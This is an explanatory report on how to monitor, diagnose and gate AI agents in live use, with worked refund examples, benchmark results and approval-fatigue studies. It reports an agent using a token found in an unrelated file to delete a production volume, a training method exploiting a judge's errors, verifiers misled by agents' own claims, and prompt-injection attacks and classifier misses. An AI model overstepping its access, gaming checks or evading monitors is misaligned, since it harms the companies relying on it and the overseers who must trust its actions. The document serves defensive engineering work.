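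The length of the traces was part of the problem. The average GAIA trace contained nearly 290,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process the SWE-bench traces at all. Models from 2026 can probably do better, but a judge still has more chances to miss something in a long trace.

### Sorting failures by type

A taxonomy, or list of failure types, lets a team count its failures by type and decide what to fix first. Deshpande and colleagues divide errors into those of reasoning, of planning and coordination, and of system execution. About 42% of the errors they found were formatting mistakes or failures to follow instructions, and many of these did little harm. Failures of the underlying systems were rare, but an agent often can't recover from them, so ranking problems by frequency alone would put them too low.

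The best-known taxonomy is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *AgentCheck* (2026) notes that it lists fourteen ways multi-agent systems fail, including faults in system design, coordination between agents and verification of results. MAST covers broken tools and servers in less detail.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) classified 397 failures described in academic papers and 1,196 reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The papers concentrated on planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports were mostly about tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Part of the difference may be that developers notice a crashed tool more easily than a poor plan.

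### Finding the step that caused the failure

An error and its visible result can be many steps apart. If the refund agent misreads the order behind C2 at step 4 and pays at step 9, fixing the payment call won't help. Researchers use "failure attribution" to mean the search for the step that caused the failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed:

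$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ turns the failure into a success}\}.$$

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

GPT-4o was tested as a judge in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the step where the mistake happened, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy.

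*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the best result on Who&When since then. Its method links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used, marks steps that may have gone wrong, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. A language model then chooses the decisive error. In one failure, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The links lead from that count back to step 16, where the correct information was available.

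With the model GLM-5.2, this method found the exact step in 52.7% of failures and came within three steps in 71.7%. Better models explain some of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues reran the three original methods with newer models, the best method reached 37.5%.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a dataset in which researchers planted the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and characters in each step. It found 90.9% of the planted errors but only 27.1% of the decisive errors in TraceElephant, a collection of natural failures.

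| Method | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | Who&When, natural | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, natural | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, planted | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, natural | 27.1% |

The planted failures are also shorter, with about 6 records each compared with 27 steps in TraceElephant, so even a guess is more likely to be right. Planting failures can also leave clues. *BLADE* (2026) removed information from its test data that revealed where the errors were. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in its own data on agents' permissions. In one source, the permission a task needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on position found all 510 unneeded permissions. The results on natural failures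 are the better guide for a company dealing with real ones.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several defensible causes, and that tests that accept only one make models look worse at finding causes than they are. For example, if the agent opened the wrong charge and the payment tool accepted a mismatched order number, fixing either error could have prevented the refund.

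*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) objects more fundamentally that engineers can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. To test a suspected cause, they have to restore the earlier state, change only the suspected cause and run the agent again. The objection also applies to the labels in Who&When, since the annotators judged from the logs what a correction would have done.

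*CARE* (2026), which concerns customer-service agents in live use, proposes such replays where feasible, varying the model, instructions and tools separately. Suppose an agent starts refunding the wrong amounts in a week when both its model and a tool description changed. If the new model refunds the right amounts with the old description, and the old model fails with the new one, the description is the likely cause. Each combination needs several runs. If the replays don't isolate a cause, *CARE* keeps the label "unknown", which is better than retraining a model to work around a broken tool.

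### Provoking failures with a simulated customer

Existing logs contain only the situations that customers happened to create. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model, called the auditor, to play a customer and look for rules that an agent will break. The auditor sees only the conversation, while separate checks examine the full trace.

In one test conversation with a simulated flight-booking agent, which had eight tools and 20 policies, the auditor asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent correctly asked for the city in its reply, but the trace showed that it had already called the search tool without that required field.

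In 50 conversations, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the 20 policies, compared with 7 for a larger untrained model and 1 for random customer requests. The agent rarely got as far as booking or changing anything, so it had little chance to break several of the policies that nobody saw it break, and the lack of observed violations is not evidence that it follows them.

PROBE also shows how a bad judge can mislead. A language model helped to judge four of the policies during training. Two people who labelled 208 of its cases agreed almost perfectly, but the judge matched their labels only 39.6% of the time. One training method came to exploit the judge's errors. The judge's reports of a missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a fixed rule confirmed none of them. When fixed rules replaced the judge, the best auditors' coverage fell from 12 policies to 11.

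### Monitoring a live agent

A company that runs an agent every day needs to know how much failure it will accept. Engineers state this as a service-level objective, a target for some measure over a fixed period. For example, the objective might be that 99.5% of refunds in any 30 days have every required lookup in the trace. The other 0.5% is the error budget, which at a thousand refunds a day allows 150 refunds with a missing lookup in 30 days. If the agent uses up the budget before the 30 days end, the team stops releasing changes and looks for the cause.

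An agent that skipped a lookup in 25.4% of its changes, as in the airline tests, would use up this budget on the first day. Wrong payments need a separate, stricter objective because they do more harm than skipped lookups.

Rules can count skipped lookups automatically, but people must review some runs to learn how many refunds were wrong. A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate. If reviewers find 3 wrong refunds in 300, the estimate is 1%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Reviewers can also read every large refund and every run that broke a rule. This finds more failures per hour, but the team must leave those extra runs out of the estimate.

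Before a new version takes over, the company can run it in shadow mode, where the new version receives copies of real cases but the harness doesn't carry out its consequential actions. The next stage is a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of real cases while the old one handles the rest.

Small trials detect rare failures slowly. Suppose the new version gets 50 of the thousand refunds each day and doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 2%. The company would need more than 1,000 runs of the new version, or at least three weeks, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If near misses doubled from 10% to 20%, about 100 runs would be enough. Near misses can therefore give an earlier warning, but only if agents that skip more checks also tend to make more wrong payments.

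An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has released a new version. The provider may update the model, a tool may return a new format, or another team may change the data. If the billing system changes the format of its charge numbers and the agent keeps using the old format, its searches for earlier refunds find nothing. No call fails, so an alarm for errors does not go off. An alarm on the share of empty results could catch the change, because searches that used to find an earlier refund in 3% of cases would now find none.

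Other useful measures include the number of lookups per run, the refunds per hundred complaints and the share of cases the agent passes to a person. The team can use the version numbers in the traces to compare the days before and after an update. It also helps to run a fixed set of test cases on stored data every day. If those results change too, a different mix of customers can't be the reason. If each of 50 measures has a 0.3% daily chance of a false alarm, the team should expect about one false alarm a week.

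Predicting which individual runs will fail is harder. Zhao and colleagues tested detectors on 660 runs from τ-bench. They measured the chance that a detector rates a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector scored 0.665 when given the whole trace and at most 0.645 on average when given only the beginning of a run. Failures were easier to detect in some programming runs, where the best score was 0.850.

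*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) warns that in new systems, faults in how the parts fit together can hide the task errors a monitor is looking for. For example, a monitor that looks for poor refund decisions will reveal little about them if the order tool fails half the time. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss critical failures.

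### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 90 bad runs and 495 good ones, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
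| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs are bad, or about 15%. In general, if a share $b$ of runs are bad, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of them and flags a share $f$ of good runs, then

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Catching every bad run would raise the share of flagged runs that are bad to only 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48% and reduce the number of flagged runs from 585 to 189. At five minutes per run, review time would fall from about 49 hours to 16.

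As the agent improves, a larger share of the flagged runs are false alarms. If only 0.1% of runs are bad, the original monitor flags about 509 runs, of which 9 are bad. Reviewers may stop reading flagged runs carefully if only one in 57 is a real failure.

A second check on the flagged runs can remove many of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first monitor and its mistakes are independent, about 106 of the original 585 runs remain flagged, and 81 of them are bad. Two judges built on the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so a fixed rule or a comparison with the payment provider's records is a better second check.

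The first monitor also misses 10 bad runs, which are among the 9,415 that nobody has a reason to open. A reviewer who reads 300 of those runs, chosen at random, has about a 28% chance of finding at least one bad run.

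## What can stop a wrong action or limit its damage?

A gate is a check outside the model that can block or delay a consequential action before it happens. Reviewing the logs afterward can reveal a wrong refund, but too late to prevent the payment. Safeguards such as delayed deletion and backups make it easier to undo wrong actions that get past the gates.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

A company can write "never refund a charge without opening its record" in the agent's prompt. The model will usually comply, as long as no summary of its context has left the instruction out. But the refund tool pays out on any valid request, so the rule holds only if the model applies it correctly before every refund. A check in the tool's own code runs every time, even if a customer has persuaded the model to ignore the rule.

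In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang and colleagues put a complete map of the company's procedure in a GPT-5.4 agent's prompt. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0% on 40 retail tasks and rose only from 25.0% to 32.5% on 40 telecom tasks. When a second model and ordinary software used the same map to guide the agent, the share was 72.5% for retail and 67.5% for telecom.

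Agents still need instructions, because many rules are not enforced by code. Even when a rule is enforced, an agent that has never seen it will keep trying actions that the code blocks.

### Checks written in code

Some tools return an error when a call breaks company policy, but others accept any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the permissive kind in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

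The researchers put four gates between the agent and its tools. Each gate is a short function:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{database}) \rightarrow \text{allow or reject}.$$

A gate checks an agent's tool call before the tool runs. It reads the current database, changes nothing and uses no language model, so the same call in the same situation always gets the same answer. If the gate rejects the call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason.

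With the gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and its pass^5 from 8.0% to 26.0%. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task produced almost the same gain in success rate. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody repeated that test. In one task, the customer makes up a story to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the gate checks the booking record, not the customer's story.

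The researchers also compared each blocked call with the correct solution.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% |
| Charge correctly for baggage | 42 | 5% |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate. The baggage gate blocked 40 correct changes and 2 wrong ones, so code that behaves predictably can still block the wrong changes.

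A gate also can't make an agent find the right action. In one task, the agent kept proposing calls that the gate rejected and failed all five runs. On retail tasks, where the tools already enforce most rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, mainly because a bug in the gates blocked valid retries. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the same policy that the tasks test and didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. The gain from gates could be smaller elsewhere.

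A refund gate could check that C1 and C2 belong to the same order, that the order's total covers only one of them, that nobody has refunded C2, and that the amount matches C2's record. Like any database check, it is safest when it runs in the same step as the write. If the gate crashes, it should hold the payment, unlike the airline gates, which let calls through when they crashed.

### Holding an action until the evidence is in

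Code can check whether an agent has looked at what it needs to see before acting, even when code can't decide whether the action is right. For example, no simple query shows whether an edit to a program will fix a bug. In *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a gate called ECLoop that makes this kind of check.

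Before a run, ECLoop has a language model read the bug report and the structure of the code, and list what the agent should observe before it edits or submits anything. One condition might be to read every function that calls the one the agent wants to change. Ordinary software identifies those functions and drops any condition it can't check. It counts a condition as met only if the recorded commands and outputs show that the agent met it, whatever the agent says. If the agent proposes an edit too early, ECLoop postpones it and lists the missing evidence.

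On 500 bug-fixing tasks, ECLoop raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 56.2% to 68.0% and MiniMax-M2.5's from 75.8% to 80.6%. The agents also used 6–12% fewer tokens, probably because they spent less effort on unproductive edits. Having the models review and revise their finished work instead lowered both scores slightly. In a separate test on 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system and 58 when ECLoop could list the missing evidence but couldn't postpone anything.

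ECLoop postpones an action at most three times, then lets it go ahead and logs the unmet conditions. This limit keeps an agent from getting stuck on a condition that is mistaken or impossible to meet, but it also weakens the gate. With each model, the agent failed 9 tasks that it had solved without ECLoop, and Xu and colleagues attribute these failures to actions released after the third postponement. A bad edit in a test does little harm, but a refund agent should pass the case to a person after the third postponement instead of issuing the refund.

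An evidence gate can confirm that the agent opened record C2, but not that the agent understood it. If software can compare the two order numbers, that is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the agent's reading.

### A second model as the gate

Some rules depend on the conversation. For example, an airline agent may book a flight only after the customer has seen the details and agreed, but the booking call looks the same whether or not that happened. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found in *POLICYGUARD* that 29 of the 43 rules in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup.

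PolicyGuard is a gate that makes a separate call to a language model before each action that changes something. The model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool, then either allows the action or blocks it and tells the agent which step is missing. ToolGuard, an earlier system, uses gates written in code that can't read the conversation. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that agents solved in all four attempts.

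| Agent | No gate | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked more than 70% of attempted changes, including many that the tasks required. With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled every forbidden request correctly in all four attempts. The gains on retail and telecom tasks were only about one percentage point. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own proposed actions with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%, so a separate verifier seems worthwhile.

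Kang and colleagues also found that the verifier wrongly passed two actions because it relied on the agent's own claims. One claim was that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 charge, and the other was that a certain flight existed. The airline's software rejected both calls, so they did no damage. But if an agent wrote "I have confirmed that C2 is a duplicate" and a verifier passed the refund on that basis, a payment system might not reject it.

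The verifier also blocked good actions. When one customer answered "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", the verifier rejected the reply because it was not the single word "yes". The agent solved that task in one of four attempts with PolicyGuard and in all four without it. The checks added 13 to 45 seconds per task, depending on the model, and cost about a cent.

A developer can hide an agent's explanations from the verifier so that they can't lead it to approve a wrong action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, where an attacker could plant text. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected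 the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

The miss rate can be far higher when requests leave the permitted scope or risk unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on 128 scenarios with such requests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the miss rate across them was 81%, partly because edits to files inside the project skip the classifier.

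Hiding tool results also prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent found an identifier in a lookup or made it up, and a refund gate requires that check. The harness could give the verifier a few fields directly from the billing database, leaving out any text that a customer can write.

### Guiding the whole procedure

A gate on the final action comes too late for some procedures. In telecom support, many required steps, such as telling the customer what to change on their phone, involve no tool call that a gate could block.

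PolicyGuide, the guided system from the comparison of prompts above, turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model identifies which step each request has reached and gives the agent its next instructions. Software stores each request's current step between messages.

With the guidance, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4% on the full set of 114 telecom tasks, compared with 20.2% for PolicyGuard. In a separate check of 160 telecom runs, 56.2% both succeeded and followed the required procedure, up from 17.5%. On retail tasks, where the order of steps matters less, the gain was under two percentage points and could be due to chance. The guidance costs about $0.40 per conversation.

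PolicyGuide was slightly worse than PolicyGuard at making GPT-5.4 refuse forbidden airline requests (91.7% against 100%). By design, its gate blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message, so an agent that repeats the call before the next message will succeed. A company that uses such a guide for refunds still needs a gate on the payment that blocks every unauthorised attempt.

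### Narrow permissions

A check stops only the actions that pass through it. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file and called the hosting provider directly, so a check in the company's usual deletion tool would not have stopped it. Limits that the provider enforces on a token are harder to get around. For example, a refund agent's credential could cover only the customer whose case is open, cap the refund amount, and expire when the case closes. Abdelwahab describes a newer connection between agents and Railway that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects the tokens cover.

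Permissions can also change with each task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a language model write a plan from the user's request before the agent read anything else. The plan lists the tools the task needs, any arguments the request determines, such as a named recipient, and sometimes the order of the calls. Code then holds any call outside the plan. Because the model writes the plan first, instructions hidden in a web page can't add to it.

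Shavit applied this method to stored runs of a GPT-4o agent under prompt-injection attack, and to runs of the same tasks without an attack.

| What the plan restricted | Attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks with a call held |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools, but not local lookups | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| Tools and arguments, but not local lookups | 4.3% | 25.4% |
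| Tools, arguments and order, but not local lookups | 2.0% | 31.6% |
| The same, but not web fetches either | 5.8% | 26.8% |

Local lookups only read the user's own data, such as a calendar or a list of payments. Exempting them from checks nearly halved the needless holds and let no additional attacks through, because the harm came from a later step that the plan still covered. Fetching a web page still needs a check, even though it looks like a read call, because an attacker can put stolen data in the address.

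These results come from replaying old logs. A live agent might find a way around a held call, or finish an ordinary task despite one. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, all 20 attacks failed even without the plan, so newer agents may benefit less from it.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes similar limits in a system for running scientific computations. Its agents can read freely and edit files in the user's project. By default, they need the user's approval to write elsewhere in the home directory, since they could otherwise alter their own permission settings.

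### Previews, delays and backups

A dry run shows what an action would do before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard lists proposed changes for the user to review and applies them only when the user deploys them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval methods for coding agents in a harness that rolls back any command the approver blocks and returns the reason to the agent. Nobody can roll back a payment this way, but a preview can still show the recipient, the amount and the customer's balance afterwards.

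Delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour wait, gives people time to notice a mistake. Abdelwahab describes the principle as keeping the point of no return as far as possible from a single click. A company can similarly approve refunds at once but send the money an hour later. The delay helps only if someone checks the refunds during that hour, so it works best with an automatic comparison of the day's refunds.

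The delay also has to cover the kind of deletion that occurs. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had deleted the tables inside a database and hoped for the same recovery as PocketOS. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway's safeguards work at the volume level.

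A backup helps only if the same mistake can't destroy it. According to another thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a backup stored inside a Railway project disappears when someone deletes the project. Railway says there that it is separating backups from volumes for this reason. A company should keep at least one recent copy under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach, and should practise restoring it.

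### When human approval works

Asking a person to approve every action is less safe than it seems because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated command requests.

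The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and at some point replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the classifier and had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may do better with their own data. These limitations don't explain the decline over a session as easily. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

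*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar decline among people who review code written by agents. As they gained experience, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits habit better than justified trust in agents that had done well, though such trust could explain some of the change.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed every action in advance. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

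*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens in a study with 80 volunteers, which helps show what an approver might need. The first screen gives little more than the proposed action. The second adds the action's arguments, and the third adds the relevant policy and a log of earlier steps. The fourth contains the same facts as the third but links the earlier steps to their combined consequence.

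A good refund request shows the clerk that C1 and C2 both belong to order A17, that the order's total is $49.99 and that C2 has no earlier refund. It should also show if this is the customer's third refund this week and takes their refund total past the $100 limit. The harness, not the agent, should fill in these facts, as with a provenance record.

The clerk in the example log took about 40 seconds to approve the refund. At that rate, a thousand refunds a day would take about 11 hours, so it makes more sense to have software decide the clear cases and send the clerk only large refunds and those where the records conflict.

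### Blocked good actions and permitted bad ones

A strict gate stops more bad actions, but also more good ones. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, a needlessly blocked one costs $B$, and a share $q$ of the gate's blocks are correct. The gate saves more than it costs if

$$\frac{L}{B} > \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The airline's baggage gate blocked 20 good changes for every bad one, so it is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than 20 times as much harm as a needless block. The gate that requires reading a record first is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than about 0.29 times as much harm as a needless block.

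The cost of a needless block depends on what happens next. If a clerk settles the case for $1 and a wrong refund costs $50, even a gate as inaccurate as the baggage gate saves money. But the clerk would see 20 good refunds for every bad one, and might start approving refunds out of habit. If there is no clerk and the company loses $200 when a blocked customer leaves, then $L/B$ is only 0.25, and even the read-first gate loses more money than it saves.

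When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A refund agent needs a similar limit so that it doesn't keep retrying a refund the gate will never allow.

How strict a gate should be also depends on whether anyone can undo the action.

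| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open C2's record | Nothing to undo | Access limits only |
| Change the status of a case | Yes | Let it through, log it and keep the old value |
| Delete a customer's file | Until the delay ends | Delay and an independent backup |
| Refund $49.99 | Only by charging the customer again | Checks in code that hold the payment if they fail |
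| Refund $5,000 | Only by charging the customer again | The same checks, then a clerk who sees the evidence |
| Send the customer a message | No | Compare the refund number with the payment record first |

A verifier that misses 17% of bad actions may be good enough for a change that someone can reverse in a minute. For a large payment, it is better used as an extra check after the checks in code. The company should decide in advance which row an action belongs to, based on the target as well as the tool, because an agent about to delete a production volume may believe it is a test volume.
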